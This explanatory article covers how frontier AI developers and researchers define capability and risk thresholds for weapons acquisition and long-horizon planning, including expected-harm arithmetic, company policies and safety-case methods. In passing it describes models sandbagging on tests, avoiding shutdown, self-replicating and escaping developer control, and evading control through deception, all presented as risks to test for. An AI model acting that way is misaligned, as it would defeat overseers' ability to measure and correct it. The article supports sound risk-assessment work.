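# Long-horizon planning and weapons acquisition in frontier AI models: how risk thresholds are defined

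## What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI model at which the developer must act, usually by adding safeguards before releasing the model or training it further. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies publish safety policies that set these thresholds in advance for their frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the limit of current ability.

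Two abilities recur in these policies in various forms. Weapons acquisition is a model's ability to gain access to existing weapons or help build new ones. The policies deal mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and the usual worry is that someone who wants such a weapon but lacks the training to get one could use a model to answer the questions that would otherwise have stopped them. Long-horizon planning is a model's ability to make, carry out and adapt plans of many dependent steps. Organising a conference takes this kind of planning because the speakers depend on the date and the date depends on the hall, so losing the hall means redoing half the plan. A model with long-horizon planning could take on the whole job and change the plan as things went wrong, whereas a model that only answers questions leaves that work to the user.

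### From a feared harm to a safeguard

The reasoning behind a threshold starts with a harm severe enough to justify special treatment. For comparison, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which an event meets if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if its economic cost runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

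A threat model describes how a specific actor could use a model's ability to cause severe harm, step by step. Analysts can start with the harm and work backwards, or start with something the model does well and ask who might misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing both. The choice of actor matters because an explanation that gets a novice past weeks of failure may teach an expert nothing, while a model too unreliable for a novice may still save an expert time. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), company thresholds often do not make clear whether they concern a novice or an expert, and tests that neglect expert attackers can underestimate the risk.

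Once analysts have written down the path, they can identify the abilities it depends on and design tests for them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common approaches. In the simplest, the developer compares the new model's scores with those of an older model it already considers safe. If the new model is weaker in every area, further testing is usually unnecessary. Otherwise, testers may look for a bottleneck, a skill whose absence currently stops most would-be attackers, and check whether the model supplies it. The most direct approach is to simulate a large part of the scenario. Novices attempt a stand-in task, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare their success rates.

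That comparison measures uplift, which is how much better an actor does with the model than with a stated baseline. The baseline is the set of tools the actor is assumed to have without the model, such as textbooks and a search engine. If 5% of novices succeed with the internet alone and 25% succeed with the internet and a model, the uplift is fivefold, or 20 percentage points. If the baseline also includes last year's models, the same new model may show almost no uplift.

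A model may score low on a test because it lacks the ability, or because it refused the question, misread a clumsy prompt, or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers try to bring out a model's full ability, for instance by trying many prompts or removing the training that makes it refuse. This is called elicitation. Without good elicitation, a low score does not establish that the model lacks the ability.

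Developers also want warning before a model reaches a capability threshold, since careful tests take time and training continues meanwhile. An alert threshold is a test score set below the capability threshold to give this warning. A capability threshold describes something a model could do in the world, such as significantly helping a person with basic technical training to obtain a weapon. Reaching the alert threshold is only a reason to investigate further whether the model has that capability.

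When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer must apply safeguards. The developer might train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor how people use it, restrict who gets access, or guard the model's files against theft. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an "if-then" structure, meaning that if the model has the ability, the protections must follow. The structure is appealing because a company can commit now without paying for protections against abilities that no model yet has. Later works treat this sequence as standard practice. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), for example, names capability testing as the dominant method of measurement and thresholds as the mechanism for escalation.

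A second judgement concerns residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 biosecurity and biology experts on how far safeguards could reduce the risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's short summary of the study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.25% in a scenario where AI gave half of non-experts a key laboratory ability. It fell back to 0.4% when the experts assumed protections against misuse of the models and a legal duty on suppliers of genetic material to screen customers and orders. These are opinions about hypothetical cases, but they show why a model with a dangerous ability may still be acceptable to release, and why part of the protection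 may lie outside the developer's control. A developer can use a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting, to explain why it thinks the residual risk is acceptable.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do. It leaves the resulting harm implicit and sets no numerical limit on risk. A risk threshold does set a limit, on the likelihood and severity of harm that is treated as acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a form this limit could take: the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points.

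The term "capability threshold" is not always used in the same way. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues defined it for their 166 expert respondents as a level of ability together with adequate safeguards. They noted that others use the term for the ability alone and treat safeguards as a response. They also distinguished red lines, which rule out an ability regardless of safeguards. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used in training. This is easy to measure, but small models can be dangerous and large ones harmless, so the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends compute thresholds only as a first filter.

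Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because they refer to the harm people care about, while a capability is only a stand-in for that harm. A company that hasn't set a risk limit has no stated reason for putting its weapons threshold at one level of skill rather than another, and no way to tell whether that threshold is as strict as the one for cyberattacks. But risk is much harder to estimate reliably than capability. They therefore recommend that companies first define risk thresholds, then use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Risk thresholds could take on a more direct role if risk estimates improve. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators ultimately have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

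Other industries use explicit risk limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Aviation regulators have long flight records and well-understood failure modes to work from, and frontier AI has neither. At a meeting during the 2025 AI Action Summit, however, some participants disputed that this was a reason to wait. According to the OECD's account, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, they pointed out that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. That seems a fair reply to anyone who wants to postpone the discussion, but the data are still missing. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking, and that companies might underestimate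 a risk, intentionally or not, to stay below a limit.

In practice, companies have mostly taken the third step without the first two. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives OpenAI only partial credit for its definition of severe harm because OpenAI does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, which makes it difficult for outsiders to compare them.

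### An invented example

The step from a risk limit to a capability limit is easiest to see as arithmetic. Anterola and colleagues take expected harm as the common unit for misuse risks and calculate it for each threat model as

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that ten groups a year attempt some kind of attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and that a successful attack kills 10,000 people. Expected deaths are 10 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 100 a year. This is an average over possible years, almost all of which have no deaths, while a rare one has 10,000. If a new model raises the chance of success to 0.5% and changes nothing else, expected deaths rise to 500 a year.

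If society had set a risk threshold of 200 expected deaths a year, the capability threshold would be 200 ÷ (10 × 10,000) = 0.002, or 0.2%. A model that raised the chance of success above 0.2% would need safeguards, and the developer would have to find a test result that corresponds to that chance. The 0.2% figure depends heavily on the other two inputs, 10 and 10,000.

| Attempts per year (invented) | Deaths per success (invented) | Chance of success at which expected deaths reach 200 |
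|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.04% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.02% |

In the last two rows, the threshold is below the 0.1% that attackers could manage without the model, so expected harm already exceeded the limit before the model existed. One response is to limit only the harm that AI adds, which Anterola and colleagues calculate by subtracting the harm expected without AI from the harm expected with it. With the first row's inputs and a limit of 200 *added* deaths, the total could reach 300 and the threshold would rise from 0.2% to 0.3%. Anyone setting a risk limit therefore has to specify whether it covers total or added harm.

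For biological attacks, nobody can measure any of the three inputs well. Anterola and colleagues describe the number of sophisticated modern attempts as effectively zero, note that nobody has observed the chance of completing a whole attack, and treat the death toll as hypothetical. They conclude that they cannot yet set a defensible number, and instead specify what evidence a future one would need. For cyberattacks, analysts can use incident records and simulated networks to correct bad estimates.

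The chance of success is the input that a model affects most directly, and tests measure only part of it. An attack has several steps, and if all of them must succeed, the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. In the invented example, the 0.1% could come from one step with a 50% chance and another with a 0.2% chance. A model that helped only with the first step could at most double the overall chance to 0.2%, by making that step certain. A model that raised the second step from 0.2% to 1% would bring the overall chance to 0.5%. A strong test result on an easy step can therefore matter less than a modest one on a hard step. Anterola and colleagues find that existing tests concentrate on steps where the barrier is information, while some steps that require physical work and hands-on skill lack agreed tests. They also warn that the simple product understates the risk if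 an attacker has several ways past the same obstacle.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, nevertheless tried the calculation with real estimates, using case studies, expert interviews and forecasts to build a six-parameter model of epidemics deliberately caused by individuals or very small groups. Righetti estimated 2,000 expected deaths a year at baseline (90% interval 146 to 35,000) and 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) if future AI systems crossed two specified capability thresholds without further safeguards. The intervals overlap across most of the range where a limit would likely be set. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median for the second estimate was 8,000. Righetti judged that crossing the two thresholds would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, a kind of link between ability and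 harm that is missing from the company's own policy. The calculation is useful for making that link and for showing which assumptions most affect the result, but it is a poor basis for setting a strict limit at any particular number of deaths.

Uplift and risk are also different quantities. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a trial in which 25% of novices with AI models completed a set of laboratory tasks, against 5% with the internet alone. This fivefold uplift raised the median forecast probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.7%, roughly a doubling. An attacker needs more than laboratory skill, and most people who acquire that skill don't want to attack anyone. In the first round of the survey, the middle half of the respondents' starting forecasts spanned a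 two-hundredfold range, from 0.005% to 1%.

### Risk compared with what?

Marginal risk is the risk one model adds, given the other models already available. Once several companies have similar models, a developer can argue that its own release adds little risk. The argument has some force, because withholding a model protects nobody if an attacker can use an equally capable one from a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum adds that measuring marginal risk against a baseline fixed in a past year could penalise a careful developer whose rivals take fewer precautions, and that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI.

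Marginal comparisons can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep". In the invented example, suppose each new model may raise the chance of success by up to 25% over what existing models already allow. If four models in a row each raise it by 20%, all four pass, but together they take it from 0.1% to about 0.21%, past the 0.2% threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* makes the same objection to company policies that compare new models with earlier AI systems, and warns of a gradual normalisation of intolerable risk. A fixed baseline avoids this because it compares all four models with the same starting point. Marginal comparisons may still help a company decide about a single release, but on their own they don't limit the total risk.

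### Why the two capabilities need different thresholds

Weapons acquisition fits the expected-harm formula fairly well, despite the problems with the inputs, because the ability is closely tied to a particular harm. An analyst can name the actor, the weapon and the obstacles, and ask how much the model lowers those obstacles. A developer can also make safeguards specific by training the model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons while still helping with unrelated tasks. There is a boundary between dangerous and harmless requests, but it isn't clean, because knowledge that helps with drug discovery can also help with a biological weapon.

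Long-horizon planning is not tied to one particular harm. The skill needed to complete a long software project would also help with a fraud, an intrusion into a computer network or a model's own attempt to escape human control. In the formula, it could raise the chance of success in many threat models at once, each by an unknown amount. It could also raise the number of attempts. Anterola and colleagues observe that when AI systems carry out cyberattacks autonomously, the volume of attacks may depend on what the AI can do rather than on how many attackers there are. A developer cannot just train the model to refuse long tasks, because they are a large part of what customers pay for.

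Long-horizon planning doesn't lead to any single harm, so thresholds for it tend to be defined by something it makes possible. The Frontier Model Forum sees consensus emerging on three domains, which are CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. Planning is not listed separately, but it contributes to the last two. Anterola and colleagues face a similar difficulty with AI systems that automate AI research, which also have no single resulting harm. For these systems they propose a threshold based on speed instead of expected harm. A model would cross it by making AI progress at least five times faster than its trend for at least three months. The closest thing to a common measure of planning is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The time horizon doesn't measure harm, so somebody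 still has to decide what length of task is dangerous, and for whom.

Better long-horizon planning could also move a model closer to a weapons threshold, even if the model learned nothing new about weapons, because obtaining a weapon is a long project with many dependent steps.

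## 2023 to mid-2024: the two capabilities are named and the first thresholds written

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., May 2023) lists weapons acquisition and long-horizon planning among nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI helped write the paper, and within a year all three companies had published policies that tried to set thresholds for some of these capabilities.

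### Nine capabilities and no levels

The other seven capabilities are cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it), and self-proliferation (a model's ability to escape its developer's systems, earn money and run other AI systems).

The definition of weapons acquisition covers both existing and new weapons. One example is a model that could assemble a biological weapon with human help, or give usable instructions for doing so. Another is a model that makes, or significantly assists with, scientific discoveries that lead to new kinds of weapon.

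The definition of long-horizon planning is more demanding. It requires a model to make "sequential plans that involve multiple steps", over a long time or at least with many interdependent steps. The model must be able to do this within and across many domains and adapt its plans sensibly to unexpected obstacles or adversaries. Its planning must also carry over to novel settings and not rely heavily on trial and error.

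Shevlane and colleagues were concerned with "extreme" harm, which included tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage, and severe disruption of the social and political order, such as the outbreak of a war between states. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be "sufficient for extreme harm", assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends itself. Under this rule, a developer can't dismiss a dangerous ability because the model has behaved well so far. Before releasing a highly dangerous model, the developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model will behave as intended.

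Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities, but noted that the user, hired workers or other AI systems could supply some of them. In a weapons project, a well-organised person might do the planning and rely on a model for technical knowledge, or a trained scientist might have the knowledge and rely on a model to manage a long project. A test of either capability alone could miss these cases. They asked for research into which combinations are most dangerous, but did not rank any.

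The paper also listed what each capability "could include" without saying how much of any capability is too much. Rearranging a holiday after a cancelled flight and running a company for a year both involve making a plan with dependent steps and adapting it to obstacles. The definition of long-horizon planning doesn't tell a developer where between them to act. The paper recommended tests that cover a wide range of difficulty, so that developers could watch a model approach "possible danger thresholds", and urged developers to write policies for responding to the results. It warned that a test stops indicating risk if developers train their models to pass it.

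### Anthropic's first thresholds

ARC Evals, a testing group that later became the independent evaluator METR, proposed a form for such policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains that a responsible scaling policy specifies what level of AI capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when further development or deployment would be too dangerous without better ones.

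Anthropic's version took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) organised it around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, which meant early signs of dangerous abilities but no significant risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe meant thousands of deaths, a lower toll than in Shevlane and colleagues' example, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model would reach ASL-3 by crossing either a misuse threshold or an autonomy threshold.

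The misuse threshold covered weapons. A model would cross it if access to the model would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" compared with a baseline of resources such as search engines and textbooks. Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". This is one way to prevent the gradual rise in risk that marginal comparisons allow. Anthropic was mainly concerned with attackers who lacked state backing. It also counted any ability that someone could bring out for less than 1% of the original training cost. A thief could probably remove a model's trained refusals for less than that, so the refusals did not affect whether the model was at ASL-3.

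This specified the baseline and the main actor but did not quantify "substantially". Anthropic was still developing its biological threat models and tests with outside experts. It acknowledged "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer" of the work, including what counts as a meaningful increase in risk.

Anthropic did set a numerical threshold for autonomy. It planned to give a model tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours, with a budget of about $1,000 per attempt. The model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and reach the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. The tests were meant to show whether a model could gather resources, navigate computer systems, avoid being shut down and succeed at "devising and executing coherent strategies", the phrase that brings long-horizon planning into the policy.

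Anthropic deliberately set this threshold low. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks, so the model would need to pass three to reach the threshold, which it would do about 77% of the time. Anthropic reasoned that developers could probably improve such a model to a much higher success rate without much difficulty.

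The low bar was part of a safety buffer. Anthropic committed to testing at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. It aimed to set the alert threshold a factor of six below the level of concern. In the worst case, a model would reach the alert threshold just after one test, and its effective compute would grow fourfold before the next. At that next test, the model would still be a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 below the level of concern.

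Anthropic would pause training if a model reached the alert threshold before the ASL-3 security measures were ready. Those measures had to make it unlikely that attackers without state backing could steal the model's files. Anthropic could release the model only if specialists had also spent many dozens of hours per subject trying to get seriously dangerous help from it with its safeguards on, and had failed. Anthropic did not define ASL-4, but promised to do so before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

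### OpenAI's scales

In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from low to critical on cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. The CBRN and autonomy scales are the relevant ones here.

| Level | CBRN | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives information about as useful as textbooks and search engines | Takes single actions on explicit instruction |
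| Medium | Gives experts "meaningfully improved assistance" in creating a known threat | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks on a small, self-contained project |
| High | Gives such assistance to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, or enables an expert to develop a novel threat | Carries out open-ended machine-learning tasks that are a significant step towards improving itself |
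| Critical | Gives such assistance to anyone, enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole engineering process through connected equipment without human intervention | Survives and replicates in the outside world with minimal instruction, copies itself out past current security, or does AI research fully autonomously |

The risk level on the CBRN scale rises mainly as the user needs less skill, from expert knowledge to an introductory university course to none. This makes the scale more specific than Anthropic's misuse threshold, and companies' later weapons definitions also depend on who receives the help. But OpenAI's "meaningfully improved" is no easier to measure than Anthropic's "substantially increase". OpenAI gave an example figure for cybersecurity, more than doubling the speed of an attacker's key tasks, but none for CBRN. It called its estimates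 of the medium, high and critical levels "speculative" and expected to refine them.

OpenAI rated each model twice. The first rating was for a version without safeguards, tuned to perform as well as possible at the misuse being tested. The second was for the model with its safeguards in place, and it measured the remaining risk on the same scale as the ability itself. OpenAI would release a model only if its second rating was medium or lower in every area, and would continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower. A model able to help a biology student create a weapon could therefore be released if safeguards brought its rating down to medium. The company's leadership would make these decisions, and its board could reverse them.

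### Google DeepMind's levels, and what became of planning

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed on 17 May 2024. It set seven "Critical Capability Levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Google DeepMind says it identified the main ways a model could cause harm in each area, then looked for the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. One of the two biosecurity levels covered a model that could significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats, and the other covered a model that could significantly enable an expert, with a PhD or above, to develop novel ones. The company was already testing for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, but left thresholds for them to a possible later version.

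It aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further tuning. If a model reached an alert threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. This was more flexible than Anthropic's promise to pause training. The company aimed to have the framework operating by early 2025.

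Google DeepMind defined the autonomy risk as misuse of models capable of "flexible action/tool use over long time horizons" and across many domains. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company used the term "exceptional agency" for the ability to carry out long-term, complex tasks. A model would reach the threshold, Autonomy level 1, by acquiring resources on its own and using them to run additional copies of itself on hardware it rents.

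By mid-2024, all three policies had separate thresholds for weapons acquisition but treated planning as part of autonomy. The first two levels of OpenAI's autonomy scale resemble a planning scale, since they distinguish single steps from chains of actions. At the critical level, however, the ability to make "unified, goal-directed plans across a variety of domains" appears only in the rationale, as something a model that survives and replicates would probably also have. Google DeepMind's Autonomy level 1 is closer to what Shevlane and colleagues list as self-proliferation than to their definition of planning.

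Thresholds based on specific autonomous tasks are easier to test. A tester can check whether a model has rented a server and started a copy of itself, whereas "adapts plans sensibly" is a matter of judgement. However, these thresholds mostly concern what a model does by itself. A model that planned a months-long project very well but left every action to a human user might stay well below the autonomy thresholds, yet it could still provide the planning that a would-be attacker lacked. Whether it would reach a weapons threshold depends on whether testers examine the whole project or only individual technical questions.

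The companies also worried about autonomy for different reasons. Anthropic was concerned that a model might act against the intentions of its designers and users. Google DeepMind treated autonomy as a misuse risk and left it to future versions of its framework to address models that act adversarially towards humans.

### Governments take up the idea

The US government wrote a similar weapons definition into *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The model also had to perform at a high level on tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The first example was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts"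 to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. The others were powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. Here too, the definition depended on the model's underlying ability, so a model met it even if its developer had added safeguards.

The order's examples did not include planning. The closest it came was in its reporting rules, which required developers to give the government any test results on "self-replication or propagation", along with results on biological weapons and details of how they protected their models from theft.

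Officials could not easily tell from the definition which models it covered, so the order temporarily used computing power instead. The reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The lower threshold for biology would cover specialised models far smaller than a general chatbot. Companies had to report on these models, but the order didn't require them to stop at any level of ability. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records, and the thresholds now in law came later.

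In May 2024, 16 companies made a broader promise at a summit in Seoul. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It would also explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. "In the extreme", the companies would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. They had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish their frameworks.

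The commitments name neither weapons nor planning. They let companies define a threshold by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or context of use, provided that someone can assess whether a model has crossed it. That freedom probably helped attract companies as different as Amazon, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai, but it also let companies comply while setting thresholds that nobody could compare. Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already released detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

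Companies had already given some reason to doubt that they would keep voluntary promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited an April 2024 Politico report on four major developers that had agreed, at the earlier Bletchley summit in the UK, to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release. According to the report, three had not yet provided access.

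### Early doubts about conditional commitments

The most detailed early criticism was *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, October 2023), by a forum author with experience of writing AI standards. It compared the new policies with ordinary risk management, in which an organisation first decides how likely and how severe a harm it will accept. The policies skipped that step. ARC Evals had suggested a weapons threshold at which a model makes most people with a life-sciences degree about as effective as specialists with PhDs. simeon_c asked why "most" was the right proportion, and whether it would be acceptable if the model did this for only 10% of them. Those questions cannot be answered without a stated limit on risk. Anthropic's statement that an ASL-3 model would be "unlikely" to survive on its own in the outside world has the same problem, because "unlikely"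 could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

simeon_c also objected that the policies had no systematic process for finding risks and seemed to overlook interactions between capabilities, the problem Shevlane and colleagues had raised in May. OpenAI's framework only partly met this objection when it appeared two months later. OpenAI acknowledged that its risk categories were likely to interact, but still rated each one separately.

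A further objection concerned what simeon_c called the "white knight clause". Anthropic allowed for "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state's reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case public as far as possible. simeon_c considered this a weakened version of an exception ARC Evals had proposed, but still thought such exceptions fatal to a commitment, because every company believes it is more responsible than its rivals.

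Paul Christiano, who developed the idea of these policies with ARC Evals, defended them in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He agreed that Anthropic's tests were "extremely rough and preliminary" and needed a clearer relationship to risk, but argued that outsiders can criticise a concrete threshold tied to a concrete action more easily than a vague promise to improve safety later. He put the chance that Anthropic's threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%. He thought very good policies might reduce the total risk tenfold, but that people could still fairly object to the word "responsible" if companies were left imposing a 1% risk of extinction. These figures are personal judgements. So are the estimates simeon_c gathered informally from forecasters and researchers, some of whom put the yearly risk of extinction from an ASL-3 system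 at up to 5%.

Both sides agreed that voluntary policies were not enough, as METR had said when it introduced the idea, but they disagreed about how the policies would affect regulation. simeon_c feared that governments would adopt a weak version and have no time to strengthen it before the danger arrived. Christiano expected the policies to make regulation easier by building experience and showing that serious precautions are legitimate. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied to simeon_c that AI's growing economic impact would keep creating opportunities for better laws. Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* described the policies as "evaluation-gated scaling" and a necessary first step for people who wanted a pause in AI development.

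In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy. It reported that it had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks, that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that it had finished one round of testing three days late. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. Christiano's point about concreteness holds up fairly well, since the policy was specific enough for these shortfalls to be visible. But Anthropic itself judged how much they mattered. It concluded that they posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

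## 2024 to 2025: how thresholds fit into safety cases

The first policies specified what a developer should do when a model crossed a threshold, but gave little reason to believe that a model below it was safe enough to release. A safety case has to supply that reason. The system is assumed to be unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, point out that a developer can't meet this burden just by following its own safety policy. It also has to justify the policy, including where it set each threshold.

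### A method from nuclear power and aviation

The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally shown that a system was safe by following detailed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that these rules did not encourage companies to assess the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the company chooses how to make the system safe, then argues that it is safe. A reviewer judges whether the argument is good enough. The method later spread to aerospace, railways, defence and self-driving cars. Buhl and colleagues think it suits frontier AI because the technology changes too quickly for regulators to write good rules, though they acknowledge there is little empirical evidence that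 safety cases work.

They divide a case into four parts. The objective is the top-level claim, which specifies what counts as safe enough. The argument breaks that claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and the evidence supports the smallest ones. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model, which safeguards are running and how long the conclusion lasts. In their sketch of a case for a frontier model, the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must stay below one in ten million per year. The scope allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and software tools, among other changes. If improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

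That objective is only an illustration, but it would be extremely hard to meet. Williams, Righetti and colleagues' experts estimated a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, which is already 30,000 times as high as one in ten million. A model that increased that risk by one part in 30,000 would reach the limit, and no test of a model can detect a change that small. Early safety cases can use capability thresholds instead.

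### Four kinds of argument

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. They give four reasons to think the diamond is safe, each corresponding to a kind of argument that an AI system is safe.

| Argument | Why the robber won't steal the diamond | Why the model won't cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | It lacks the ability, even with every restriction removed |
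| Control | The robber is in jail | Monitoring and other restrictions stop it, or stop the people using it |
| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | It could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended |
| Deference | The head of the security service vouches for the diamond | A credible AI adviser judges it safe |

They expect developers to rely on these arguments roughly in that order as models improve. Inability arguments are the easiest to support now because developers already run the necessary tests. They can also be very convincing, since a weak model can't do much harm however it behaves. But they no longer apply once a model is capable enough to do serious harm. Clymer and colleagues think a system able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. Buhl and colleagues also expected inability arguments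 to fail as models improved, and warned in October 2024 that there were no well-established methods for making the alternative arguments.

### An inability argument, step by step

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. It uses no real model or test results, but it shows how many separate claims a statement such as "the model is below the threshold" depends on. It also marks "defeaters", reasons why a claim might not hold despite the evidence for it.

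The top claim is that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues split this risk into conventional attacks, which analysts can list and test for, and novel ones, which they can't. For novel attacks, the developer has to show that it is watching for them, will revise the safety case if one appears, and can take the model offline in an emergency. This part of the case fails if harm happens faster than anyone can respond, or if the developer is unwilling to withdraw a profitable product.

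For conventional attacks, the developer next writes threat models that combine an actor, a method and a target. In the worked example, a person with no technical expertise tries to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and the developer claims that the model can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer starts by testing the attacks that require the least sophisticated abilities, on the reasoning that a model unable to help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. This avoids having to test every possible attack, but it depends on analysts correctly identifying the easiest ones, and governments may keep some methods secret.

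The developer then chooses proxy tasks, safe exercises that stand in for the dangerous activity. Goemans and colleagues use "capture-the-flag" problems, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. To set a passing score, the developer needs to know how non-experts and apprentices perform with only internet search to help them. This step fails if the exercises are unlike real attacks, or if a developer under commercial pressure picks tasks that its model performs badly on.

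Finally, the developer tests the model and argues that its low score reflects a lack of ability. It should test both people working with the model and the model working as an agent, because a skilled attacker might build software around the model that does better than a conversation with it. Testers should keep improving the prompts, tools and additional training until further effort brings little gain. An attacker with better training data than the testers could still get more out of the model, so Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the threshold conservatively. They considered it very unlikely that models in 2024 could underperform on purpose, but included the possibility as a way the argument could fail.

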